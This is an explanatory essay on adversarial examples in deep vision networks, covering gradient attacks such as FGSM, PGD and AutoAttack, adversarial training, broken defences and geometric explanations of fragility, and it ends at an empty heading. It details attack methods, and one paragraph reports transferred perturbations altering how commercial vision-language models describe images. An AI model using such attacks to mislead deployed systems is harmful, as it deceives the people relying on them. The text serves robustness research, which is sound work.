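# Adversarial examples in deep vision networks, and whether part-whole structure and Bayesian scene inference make perception robust

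## What adversarial examples are and how robustness is measured

An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change that makes a machine-learning model misclassify it, while a person still sees the original class. In the best-known case, a network correctly classified a photograph of a panda, but labelled it a gibbon after a change to its pixels too small for anyone to notice.

Researchers have known about adversarial examples in deep neural networks since 2013 and have written thousands of papers on attacks and defences, but they still disagree about the cause. Some think the solution is to build vision models that find the parts of an object, or that work out what scene produced the image. Judging these proposals requires knowing how an attack works and what a robustness figure means.

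### From pixels to class scores

A classifier receives an image as a grid of numbers, with one number per pixel for a greyscale picture and three for a colour one. A convolutional network passes this grid through a series of layers to produce one score for each class. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) trained a small network on 28-by-28-pixel pictures of clothing. This network is simple enough to follow from end to end.

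Its first layer has 32 filters. A filter is a 3-by-3 grid of weights that slides across the picture. At every position, the network multiplies the nine pixel values by the nine weights and adds up the products. A filter with positive weights on its left side and negative ones on its right therefore gives a large number wherever the picture goes from bright to dark, left to right. This yields 32 maps of 28 by 28 numbers. The network sets all negative values to zero (the ReLU operation) and then keeps only the largest value in each 2-by-2 block, which shrinks the maps to 14 by 14. A second layer repeats the procedure with 64 filters, each covering a 3-by-3 patch across all 32 maps. Its output shrinks to 64 maps of 7 by 7, or 3,136 numbers, and each of the ten class scores is a weighted sum of all of them.

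A function named softmax turns the scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}$$

The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network assigns to the correct class $y$. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 90% and about 4.6 when it is 1%.

Training starts from random weights. For each batch of images, the computer uses the chain rule of calculus to work backwards through the layers and find how steeply the loss would rise or fall if each weight increased slightly. The list of these slopes is called the gradient. The computer then moves each weight a small distance against its slope and repeats the process with the next batch, making many passes through the data.

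The backward calculation can also continue past the first layer to the pixels, where it shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel. Most attacks use this information to change the image so that the loss goes up, while keeping the weights fixed.

### The 2013 discovery

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, expected a good classifier to be stable near the images it gets right, since a tiny change to a picture does not normally change what it shows. They tested this by searching for the smallest perturbation $r$ that would make a classifier $f$ give a label $l$ of their choice to an image $x$:

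$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

The last condition keeps all $m$ pixel values valid. They could not solve the problem exactly for a deep network, so they approximated the solution with a standard optimisation routine. For every network and image they tried, they found an adversarial example that was hard to tell from the original. One network was AlexNet, then a leading classifier of photographs. In their published examples, which they picked at random, AlexNet labelled every altered picture an ostrich. The average distortion was about 0.0065 on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

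Random noise does far less harm than adversarial perturbations, so the direction of a change matters much more than its size. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits barely readable to people, but the network still got 51% of them right.

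The group also found that a perturbation computed for one network often fools another. They split the MNIST training images into two halves, trained a small network on each, and tested the second network on adversarial examples made for the first. The second network's error rose from 2.1% on clean images to 5.9%. When they enlarged the same perturbations to a standard deviation of 0.1, its error reached 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of that size. The two networks shared no training images, which makes it hard to attribute the weakness to the peculiarities of one training set. These were small networks without convolutions, and the paper has no comparable figures for AlexNet.

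This kind of transfer lets an attacker target a model without having access to it. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) computed perturbations on publicly available networks and used them to change how commercial vision-language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, described images.

### How large a change counts as small

To compare attacks, researchers fix a perturbation budget, the largest change an attacker may make. They state it as a norm, which is a way of measuring the size of a perturbation $\delta$, and a number. Three norms are common:

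- L-infinity is the largest change to any single value, $\max_i |\delta_i|$.
- L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$.
- L0 is the number of values that change at all, by whatever amount.

The most common budget is 8/255 in the L-infinity norm. Image files usually store brightness in whole steps from 0 to 255, so the attacker may change each value by up to 8 steps, or 3.1% of the full range. A value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. The attacker may change the values of every pixel in every colour channel at once, raising or lowering each one as needed. An image in CIFAR-10, a test collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 such values.

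L2 budgets, unlike L-infinity budgets, let an attacker change one value a lot by changing the others less. The usual L2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale, which allows a change of 2.3 brightness steps to each of the 3,072 values, or of half the range to a single value. For ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the usual L-infinity budget is 4/255.

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) states that no norm perfectly measures what people see as similar. For example, moving a picture one pixel to the left hardly changes how it looks but can produce an enormous L-infinity distance. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) therefore treat resistance to small norm-bounded changes as necessary but not sufficient for robustness in *RobustBench*, a public ranking of defended models.

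### Two attacks

The 2013 search was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method, which they derived from their view that networks respond almost linearly to their inputs:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $\theta$ the network's weights, $y$ the correct label and $\varepsilon$ the budget. The attacker computes the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel, then raises pixels with a positive slope by $\varepsilon$ and lowers those with a negative slope by $\varepsilon$. The attacker then clips any pixel value outside the valid range to the nearest valid value. An L-infinity budget limits each pixel separately, so this would be the best possible attack if the loss were linear.

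The panda example comes from this paper and uses $\varepsilon = 0.007$. The paper's MNIST experiments used $\varepsilon = 0.25$, which visibly changes the digits but leaves them easy for people to read. One network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

Real losses curve, and one large step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

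$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^t + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

The procedure runs as follows.

1. Start at the original image, or at a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image and move each pixel by the step size $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Project, which is the operation $\Pi$: if a pixel has drifted outside the set $\mathcal{S}$ of allowed changes, pull it back to the edge. For L-infinity this only means cutting its total change down to $\varepsilon$.
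4. Repeat for a fixed number of steps, and perhaps start again from other random points and keep the worst result.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at different points but with very similar losses. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD.

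### Adversarial training

The same paper gave the main defence its standard form. Ordinary training looks for weights with a low average loss on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights with a low average loss on the worst allowed version of each image:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Each training step approximates the inner maximum by running PGD on every image in a batch against the current network, then works toward the outer minimum by updating the weights on the resulting images. Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps per batch for CIFAR-10, which takes roughly eight times as much computation as ordinary training. Danskin's theorem implies that the gradient at the worst-case image is a valid direction for the outer problem. Its assumptions do not strictly hold for networks with ReLU, but the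 training loss still fell steadily.

Adversarial training works poorly when the attack that generates its training examples is weak. Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained a network on one-step examples, which cut its error on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Mądry's group found that at larger perturbation budgets, networks trained this way overfit to the one-step attack and had no resistance to PGD. Network size also mattered, as small networks trained against PGD sometimes assigned every image to one class.

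With ordinary training, their large CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy (the share of unaltered test images it classified correctly) of 95.2%. Adversarial training at a budget of 8/255 lowered this to 87.3%. The adversarially trained network's accuracy was 56.1% against the one-step method, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% against twenty steps.

### Why robust accuracy is an upper bound

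The last three figures all describe the same network. Its true robust accuracy is the share of test images that it classifies correctly under every perturbation in the budget, but nobody can try them all. Even counting only whole brightness steps, a CIFAR-10 image has around $10^{3780}$ neighbours within 8/255. Croce and colleagues point out that computing the exact figure is NP-hard even for a network with one layer. A successful attack proves that the network is not robust on that image, but when an attack fails, a better one might still succeed. A reported robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true one, and a poor attack makes a model look more robust than it is. Certified methods give a lower bound by proving that no perturbation in the budget can change the answer, but this bound is often far too pessimistic.

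Researchers usually assume a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows everything about the model, including its gradients. Many early defences did well under this assumption because they relied on obfuscated gradients, which are missing, random or misleading, so attacks failed to find adversarial examples that still existed. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that one leading conference had accepted that year and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially.

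One clear case is thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The encoding changes in jumps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and gives gradient descent no direction to follow. Its designers had measured 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their own attack. Athalye and colleagues ran the network forwards as normal but replaced the encoding with a smooth approximation on the backward pass, and accuracy fell to 0%. They used the same method on PixelDefend, which cleaned each image with a generative model before passing it to an ordinary classifier, and accuracy fell from 46% to 9%. Against defences that add randomness, they averaged the gradient over many random draws.

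They also warned that something is wrong with an evaluation if a one-step attack beats an iterative one, if an attack without access to gradients beats one that has it, or if an unlimited budget does not bring accuracy to zero. Mądry's adversarial training showed none of these signs, and the three authors could not reduce its accuracy below what the original paper had claimed.

### AutoAttack and its limits

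Even PGD on an honest network can fail for dull technical reasons. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified two: a badly chosen step size and the cross-entropy loss itself. When a network is extremely confident, $p_y$ rounds to exactly 1 and the gradient of the loss becomes zero. Multiplying all the scores by a thousand changes none of the network's decisions, yet it can blind the attack. Their answer was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to tune:

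1. A version of PGD on the cross-entropy loss that begins with large steps and halves them when progress stalls.
2. The same algorithm with a ratio in place of the cross-entropy loss. In its basic form the attack takes the correct class's lead over its strongest rival, divides it by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, and tries to push the result below zero. Rescaling the scores leaves the ratio unchanged. AutoAttack uses a variant that aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
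3. FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses into another class.
4. Square Attack, a random search that reads only the output scores and needs no gradient.

Each attack runs only on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier attacks. Croce and Hein tested the set of attacks on 49 published models that use no randomness, and found lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one. The difference was more than ten percentage points for 13 models. One CIFAR-10 model had 89.48% accuracy under the first attack and 0% under the second.

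AutoAttack is still the standard tool for measuring robustness, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), and RobustBench uses it to rank models. Of the ranked CIFAR-10 networks listed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), the most robust has a robust accuracy of 75.28%. RobustBench admits only models with usable gradients, no randomness and no optimisation loop at test time, because AutoAttack is less reliable on other models. The last rule excludes any model that recognises an image by searching for its causes.

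Evaluations can also overestimate the robustness of models that satisfy all the rules. One such model had a published robust accuracy of 52.4%, but AutoAttack reduced it to 18.5%, and Square Attack with thirty random restarts reduced it to 7.4%. AutoAttack now prints a warning when Square Attack finds noticeably more adversarial examples than the gradient attacks.

A more recent defence gives a ten-class network twenty outputs, one real and one dummy for each class, and accepts either as the right answer. AutoAttack lowers only the real output, so the network assigns the image to the matching dummy, which the defence still counts as correct. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, lowered both outputs together, and measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 58.61% to 29.52%.

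Their attack is adaptive, meaning that it was designed against the particular defence under test. Building such an attack takes skill. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defences whose developers had tried adaptive attacks and failed to break them. They concluded that designing adaptive attacks cannot be automated. For an unusual architecture, then, a good AutoAttack score is only weak evidence of robustness until someone competent has tried to break that particular model.

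### Two kinds of classifier

Some of the proposed cures change what the model learns, and Bayes' rule is the easiest way to see how. For an image $x$ and a class $y$ it states

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)\,p(y)}{p(x)}$$

The left side is the probability of the class given the image. On the right, $p(x \mid y)$ is the probability of this image among images of that class, $p(y)$ is how common the class is, and $p(x)$ is the overall probability of the image. Suppose a scrawled digit is three times as probable among 3s as among 8s, but 8s are twice as common. The odds are then three to two in favour of a 3, so if the digit must be a 3 or an 8, the probability that it is a 3 is 60%.

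A discriminative classifier, such as the softmax network described above, learns $p(y \mid x)$ directly. A generative classifier learns $p(x \mid y)$, in effect a model of what each class looks like, and picks the class for which $p(x \mid y)\,p(y)$ is largest. A softmax network must divide a total probability of 100% among its classes for any input, even television static, and may classify the static as a shirt with high confidence. A generative classifier can in principle assign the static a low probability under every class and reject it as fitting none.

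### Five views of the problem

The geometric view holds that we should expect most networks to be fragile, because in a space of thousands of dimensions nearly every image lies close to a boundary between classes. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) is a recent statement of this view. Other researchers blame the features that networks learn, which may predict the label well but flip under a tiny change, or may be so crowded together inside the network that they interfere with one another. Advocates of part-based models think a classifier should locate an object's parts, such as a head or a wheel, and use them to identify the object. Those who favour a part-whole hierarchy add that the parts must also fit together in the right spatial relations, as objects do within a scene. Researchers who see perception as inference think a model should recognise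 an image by finding the causes that would best reproduce it.

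## The view that high-dimensional geometry makes networks fragile

The earliest version of the geometric view needs nothing more complicated than a weighted sum. Goodfellow and colleagues took a model whose score is $w^\top x$, the sum of each input times its weight, and let an attacker change every input by at most $\varepsilon$. The best attack is then the fast gradient sign method, which here follows the sign of each weight and moves the score by

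$$\max_{\|\eta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} w^\top \eta \;=\; \varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| \;=\; \varepsilon\, m\, n$$

Here $\eta$ is the perturbation, $n$ the number of inputs and $m$ the average size of a weight.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs. Suppose every weight has size 0.01 and each input can change by up to 8/255, the usual limit. Changing one input by that amount then moves the score by about 0.0003, but changing all 3,072 in the right directions moves it by 0.96. If the signs are random, most of the changes cancel and the score typically moves by 0.017, which is $\sqrt{3072}$, or about 55, times less. If the score is one class's lead over another, a drop of 0.96 is enough to lower a 72% probability to 50%.

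This is why random noise does little harm and makes poor training data. Goodfellow and colleagues trained two digit classifiers on noisy images as a control. The networks misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of one-step adversarial examples, about the same as the 89.4% for a network trained without noise.

### What survives of the linearity argument

In the formula, damage grows in proportion to the number of inputs, $n$, only if the weights stay the same size as images get larger. Engineers start larger networks with smaller weights, around $1/\sqrt{n}$, to keep the scores in the same range. The damage is then $\varepsilon \sqrt{n}$. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that this square-root growth holds at the start of training for many standard architectures.

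Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, argued that high dimension alone does not produce adversarial examples even in linear models, since they could define classes of images on which linear models have none. They also found that the perturbations that fool a linear model on handwritten 3s and 7s look nothing like the ones that fool a deep network on photographs. In their explanation, real images occupy a thin sheet within the space of all pixel grids. A boundary can separate the training images correctly and still lie at a shallow angle to the sheet, so that a short step off the sheet takes an image across the boundary. This tilting is a form of overfitting, and a strong penalty on large weights reduces it.

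Goodfellow and colleagues also argued that networks are fragile because they are too linear. Later results count against this. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, found that adversarial training makes the loss much less curved around the data, so robust networks are more linear there than ordinary ones. Penalising curvature without adversarial training gave about the same robustness. Qin, Martens and Gowal (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, trained networks to behave linearly near the training images and reached 47% robust accuracy on ImageNet at a perturbation size of 4/255, a record at the time. A linear function is fragile only if its slopes are large, because the attacker's gain is $\varepsilon \sum |w_i|$, which can be small.

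### A theorem about random convolutional networks

Theorists have asked whether what happens in a weighted sum also happens in a deep network, where many layers lie between the pixels and the score. They usually study networks with random weights, which are easier to analyse. The first results covered fully connected networks. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) extended them to convolutional networks, but its perturbations were larger than necessary and it gave no method for finding them. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, by Amit Daniely and Idan Mehalel, shows that smaller perturbations are enough and how to find them.

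"Most" in the title refers to random draws of the weights. The theorem concerns a network with two classes, whose answer is the sign of a single score, and it makes these assumptions:

- The weights are independent Gaussian random numbers, scaled as in a standard initialisation.
- The number of layers is fixed while the image may grow.
- The number of channels (maps per layer) does not increase too much from one layer to the next. It must also be at least a constant times the logarithm of the number of image positions, and no larger than the number of positions.
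- The activation function is smooth, with bounded first and second derivatives. This excludes ReLU itself but allows smooth versions of it.

Fix any image whose values lie between −1 and 1. With probability at least 95%, one step of gradient descent on the pixels, of a length that does not grow with the image, reverses the network's answer. For an image $x$ with $N$ values, most of them not close to zero, this means an adversarial example at L2 distance of order

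$$\frac{\|x\|_2}{\sqrt{N}}$$

This ratio is the root-mean-square pixel value, about 0.5 for a mid-grey picture. The usual L2 budget for CIFAR-10 also happens to be 0.5, although the theorem's bound includes an unspecified constant factor. No general theorem could guarantee a much smaller adversarial perturbation, because even a random linear classifier requires one of this order.

The proof combines three facts, each of which holds with high probability. The score is at most some constant $a$ in size. Its gradient at the image has length at least $C$. Within a distance of $2a/C$ from the image, the gradient changes by no more than $C/3$, so it stays at least $2C/3$ long. An attacker who walks downhill for a distance of $2a/C$ therefore lowers the score by at least

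$$\frac{2a}{C}\cdot\frac{2C}{3} = \frac{4a}{3} > a$$

and a positive score becomes negative.

The third fact is hard to prove because the gradient could change sharply if some layer greatly amplified certain patterns. A convolution reuses the same few weights at every position, so it contains far less randomness than an ordinary random matrix of its size, and standard results about random matrices do not apply directly. Daniely and Mehalel split the image into spatial frequencies. A convolution never mixes frequencies, so it acts on each one as a small random matrix, and they showed that none of these matrices amplifies its input by more than a constant factor.

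The theorem is about very large networks. One step of the proof allows a failure probability of up to $|G|e^{-0.005d}$ for a layer with $|G|$ positions and $d$ channels. With 32 by 32 positions, this bound falls below 5% only at about 2,000 channels, more than the 1,024 that the assumptions permit. Small networks may well behave the same way, but the proof does not show that they do.

### From random weights to trained ones

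The larger gap is that networks in use don't have random weights. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) point out in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* that properties of random networks may disappear in training, and they prove a result about trained ones. The result covers two-layer ReLU networks whose training examples have $d$ inputs each, lie at distance $\sqrt{d}$ from the origin, and are nearly at right angles to one another.

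A robust network can be constructed for such data. Each of its neurons responds to exactly one training example, and reversing an answer takes a perturbation of length proportional to $\sqrt{d}$, comparable to the distance between examples. But gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, produces a different network. When neither class is rare, a perturbation of order $\sqrt{d/m}$ is enough to make this network err, where $m$ is the number of examples. If $m$ grows in proportion to $d$, that length stays constant as the images get larger.

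The perturbation is proportional to $\sum_i y_i x_i$, the sum of the examples in one class minus the sum of those in the other. The same vector, with its sign switched according to the class, fools the network on every training example. It depends only on the data, so it also fools any other two-layer network trained by gradient flow on the same data. This is one explanation for the transfer between networks that Szegedy's group saw in 2013.

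The theorem covers only small datasets. Even if the training examples are exactly at right angles to each other, it allows only about a third as many examples as input dimensions. For images of CIFAR-10's size, that is about 1,000 examples, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. But in experiments with datasets much larger than the number of input dimensions, Vardi and colleagues found that the same perturbation still changed almost all the answers.

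Other work also finds that training favours fragile solutions. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) proves that gradient flow can reach networks that classify new data well but are fragile, even though robust networks exist for the same task. According to *Feature Averaging* (2024), gradient descent tends to merge many localised features, each fairly robust by itself, into a single fragile one.

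Even when training favours a robust solution, it may take too long to reach one. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, studied a two-neuron network trained on two points, −1 and 1. The most robust boundary is at 0, and gradient descent approaches it, but the remaining error shrinks only as $1/\ln t$ after $t$ steps. Halving the error therefore requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to about a million.

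The robust network that Vardi and colleagues constructed takes the same high-dimensional inputs as the fragile one that training produces. High dimension lets an attacker add up many small changes, but the fragility also depends on which of the available solutions training produces.

### Why a tiny set of errors can be close to everything

A separate geometric argument concerns volume. On a sphere of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, two random points are about 1.4 apart. If a classifier is wrong on one-millionth of the surface, at least half of the sphere lies within about 0.09 of an error, whatever shape the region of errors has. This follows from the isoperimetric inequality. Among all regions of the same size, a round cap has the least area within any given distance of it, and in this many dimensions even a cap covering one-millionth of the sphere has half of the sphere within about 0.09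 of it.

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) built a dataset to study this effect. Its two classes are points on two concentric spheres. One experiment, described in the essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, used spheres with radii of 1 and 1.3 and a network whose decision boundary was an ellipsoid that should have fitted between them. After training on a million points, the network made no errors on ten million new ones. Yet most of the ellipsoid's axes were too short or too long, so parts of the spheres were on the wrong side of the boundary. Gilmer's group proved that, for this dataset, the only way to make a model much more robust is to reduce its error rate.

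Photographs are not spread evenly over a sphere, and for them robustness is less closely tied to error rate. Mądry's adversarially trained network misclassified 12.7% of clean CIFAR-10 images, compared with 4.8% for the ordinary network, but was far more robust.

### The perceptual manifold

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer the most ambitious recent version of the geometric view. They attribute fragility to the size of the set of images that a network accepts as a given class, which they name its perceptual manifold:

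$$\mathrm{PM} = \{x \in [0,1]^D \;:\; p(c \mid x) > 0.9\}$$

where $D$ is the number of inputs and $c$ the class. If the set of "cat" images has almost as many dimensions as the whole space, they argue, it must pass very close to every other image, including every dog.

To collect members of the set, they start with an image of uniform random noise. They repeatedly change the pixels in the direction that raises the log-probability of "cat", clip any value that leaves the valid range, and stop when the probability passes 90%. They gathered about a million samples this way on CIFAR-10.

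They measured the samples' dimension in two ways. The participation ratio uses the eigenvalues $\lambda_j$ of the samples' covariance matrix, which are the amounts of variance along each of its principal directions:

$$d_{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

If the samples vary equally in $k$ directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is $k$. If they vary in only two directions, with three times as much variance in one as in the other, the ratio is 1.6.

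The two-nearest-neighbour method estimates dimension from each sample's distances to its closest neighbour, $r_1$, and its second closest, $r_2$. In few dimensions the second neighbour is often much farther away, but in many dimensions the distances are nearly equal. For $d$ dimensions, the share of samples with $r_2/r_1$ below $\mu$ should be $1-\mu^{-d}$, so half the samples have a ratio under 1.41 if $d=2$ and under 1.035 if $d=20$. The number of samples needed for an accurate estimate grows exponentially with $d$, so the large values are lower bounds.

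| Model and images | Inputs | Participation ratio, photographs | Participation ratio, model | Two-neighbour, photographs | Two-neighbour, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 10 | about 3,060 | about 20 | at least 500 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 10 | about 250 | about 24 | about 150 |
| CLIP, "a photo of a cat", small images | 3,072 | 10 | 2,650 | 21 | at least 412 |
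| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | about 20 | over 135,000 | about 45 | at least 3,450 |
| Ordinary ImageNet network | 150,528 | about 20 | over 130,000 | not measured | not measured |

CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, has no fixed list of classes, so Salvatore and colleagues defined the accepted set for a text as the images whose cosine similarity to it is at least 0.6. As a control, they used the meaningless prompt "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg". The accepted set for this prompt had the same dimension as those for real descriptions such as "a photo of a bedroom", and all the samples looked like static.

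### From dimension to distance

To connect dimension with fragility, the group replaced the perceptual manifold with a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid whose centre is a random point in the cube of possible images. The average squared distance from another random point $x$ to this ellipsoid is then approximately

$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\left\{0,\ \sqrt{\frac{d}{6}} - R_{\text{eff}}\right\}^2$$

The squared difference between two random points averages 1/6 per coordinate. Moving within the ellipsoid can cancel the difference in $d$ of the directions, while the other $D-d$ contribute in full, which gives the first term. The second term applies when the ellipsoid is too small to cancel that difference fully; $R_{\text{eff}}$ is the root mean square of its radii.

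With 3,072 inputs, the first term is 509 for a 20-dimensional ellipsoid and 2 for a 3,060-dimensional one. In the group's simulation, with radii between 6 and 30, the total fell from about 500 to about 50 as the dimension rose.

But the model also shows a weakness in the argument, because a set can extend in every dimension and still be small and far away. With $d = 3{,}072$ and $R_{\text{eff}} = 1$, the squared distance is about 468, almost as large as for the 20-dimensional ellipsoid, so dimension is not a substitute for volume. The distances are also too long to explain ordinary adversarial examples. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, whereas changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 moves an image only 1.7. The ellipsoid model makes it plausible that larger accepted sets lie closer to other images, but it does not predict that an attacker can reach those sets within the usual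 perturbation limit.

### The test across 18 networks

The hypothesis predicts that more robust networks have lower-dimensional accepted sets, and that those sets are farther from a random image. Salvatore and colleagues tested both predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from 0% upwards, most of them from the RobustBench ranking.

Both predictions were correct. Dimension fell as robust accuracy rose, although nobody had trained these networks to reduce it. The squared distance from the starting noise was about 600 for the lowest-dimensional sets and approached zero for the highest. Starting from photographs of other classes gave slightly shorter distances but almost the same order of networks. The trends also held on ImageNet, where the comparison included only networks with at least 70% clean accuracy.

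The samples also changed. A network with 43.2% robust accuracy had participation ratios between 1,397 and 3,016, depending on the class, and all its samples looked like noise. In a network with 71.1% robust accuracy, the classes with the lowest ratios (deer at 80, dog at 133 and horse at 140) produced recognisable animals. I find this the most convincing part of the evidence, because the definition of a participation ratio doesn't require samples from a low-ratio class to be recognisable.

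### Does high dimension cause the fragility?

The participation ratio of an ordinary network's samples depends heavily on the noise they started from. Uniform noise varies equally in every direction, so its participation ratio is 3,072 at CIFAR-10's image size, and an estimate from a million noise samples would be about 3,063. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network scored about 3,060. On ImageNet, a million noise samples would give about 131,000, and the ordinary network scored just over 130,000. These networks classify noise as a cat after a tiny change, so the samples are still noise when the search stops. Salvatore and colleagues found that the samples have the flat frequency spectrum of white noise.

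The search has to travel much farther when the network is robust, which erases more of the starting noise and lowers the ratio. Dimension, distance and robust accuracy therefore all partly measure how much an image must change before the network changes its answer, so they should correlate whether or not dimension causes fragility.

The 90% threshold also excludes many ordinary photographs of cats from a robust network's "cat" set, because robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident on the CIFAR-10 test images they classify correctly. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a constant greater than one would raise its confidence and enlarge the set without changing its decisions or its true robust accuracy. CLIP has a similar problem, since photographs usually reach a similarity of about 0.3 with a simple caption, half of what the group required.

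*What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper by two of the same researchers, suggests the opposite. It measured the dimension of the set of images that a network confidently assigns to a given class. The researchers took random slices through the space of images, each passing through a training image of another class, and searched each slice for an image in the set. Lower-dimensional slices are enough to find a higher-dimensional set, so the smallest slice dimension that reliably works indicates the set's dimension. For all ten CIFAR-10 classes, the set had more than 3,000 dimensions. Across many networks, those with higher-dimensional sets tended to be more accurate and more resistant to random noise and to 15 kinds of image corruption, such as those in a standard test set.

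The two findings can both be true, because resisting random corruption is different from resisting an attacker, and the methods measure dimension differently. But they rule out any simple rule that fewer dimensions make a better network. A causal test would train networks to have smaller accepted sets, without using adversarial examples, and then attack the networks. Moosavi-Dezfooli's group ran this kind of test for curvature, but Salvatore's group has not run one for dimension.

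### What would a person accept as a cat?

The human side of the comparison is even weaker. The figure of 10 to 20 dimensions describes photographs in a dataset, but a person would also recognise a cat in a drawing, in a photographic negative or through a dirty window. If one photograph of a cat were copied a million times, with different random noise of up to 8/255 per value added to each copy, people would call every copy a cat. The copies would differ only in their noise, which varies equally in all directions, so their participation ratio would be close to 3,072.

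The group therefore compared images that cameras happened to record with images found by an optimiser. A fair comparison would search for the limits of human recognition in the same way, which is much harder than searching for a network's. Networks confidently label static as a cat and people do not, so there is a real mismatch between them, but the figures of 10 and 3,060 do not measure its size.

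### What the geometric view predicts for structured models

If the geometric view is right, models built from parts or from a description of the scene can only become robust by accepting fewer images. Goodfellow and colleagues tried an early version of this idea with radial basis function units, which respond strongly only near a stored example. A shallow network of these units still misclassified 55.4% of one-step adversarial digits, but with low confidence. The units also generalised poorly because they tolerate very little change in the digit, and every deeper version that resisted attack well enough had high training error. A model can easily reject static by rejecting nearly everything, but it is hard to reject static while still accepting cats in new poses.

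Structure might help by specifying which image changes a model should tolerate. A part-based model could reject static because static contains no ears or paws, a part-whole hierarchy could reject ears in the wrong place, and a model that infers the scene could reject any image it cannot reproduce. The group's sampling procedure can test all three directly by starting with noise, raising the model's confidence in "cat", and checking whether a cat appears.

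Requiring several parts may not by itself shrink the set by much. Fort and colleagues found that averaging independently trained networks removes dimensions from the set roughly in proportion to the number of networks, at least for small groups. If one network's set lacks 50 of the 3,072 dimensions, the set for a group of five lacks about 250. If the part detectors are ordinary networks and combine in the same way, requiring five parts would still leave an attacker more than 2,800 dimensions to work in.

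## The view that networks rely on fragile or crowded features

Geometry can explain how thousands of tiny changes add up to a wrong answer, but not why a network gives weight to patterns that people cannot see. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that networks use these patterns because they help predict the label in ordinary photographs. Training that rewards only accuracy does not favor a cat's ears over a faint texture that tends to appear with cats.

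Researchers who study the internals of networks have proposed a newer explanation. They think a network stores more features than it has dimensions, which they call superposition. The features then overlap, so an attacker can shift one of them by slightly changing many others.

### Useful features that a small change can flip

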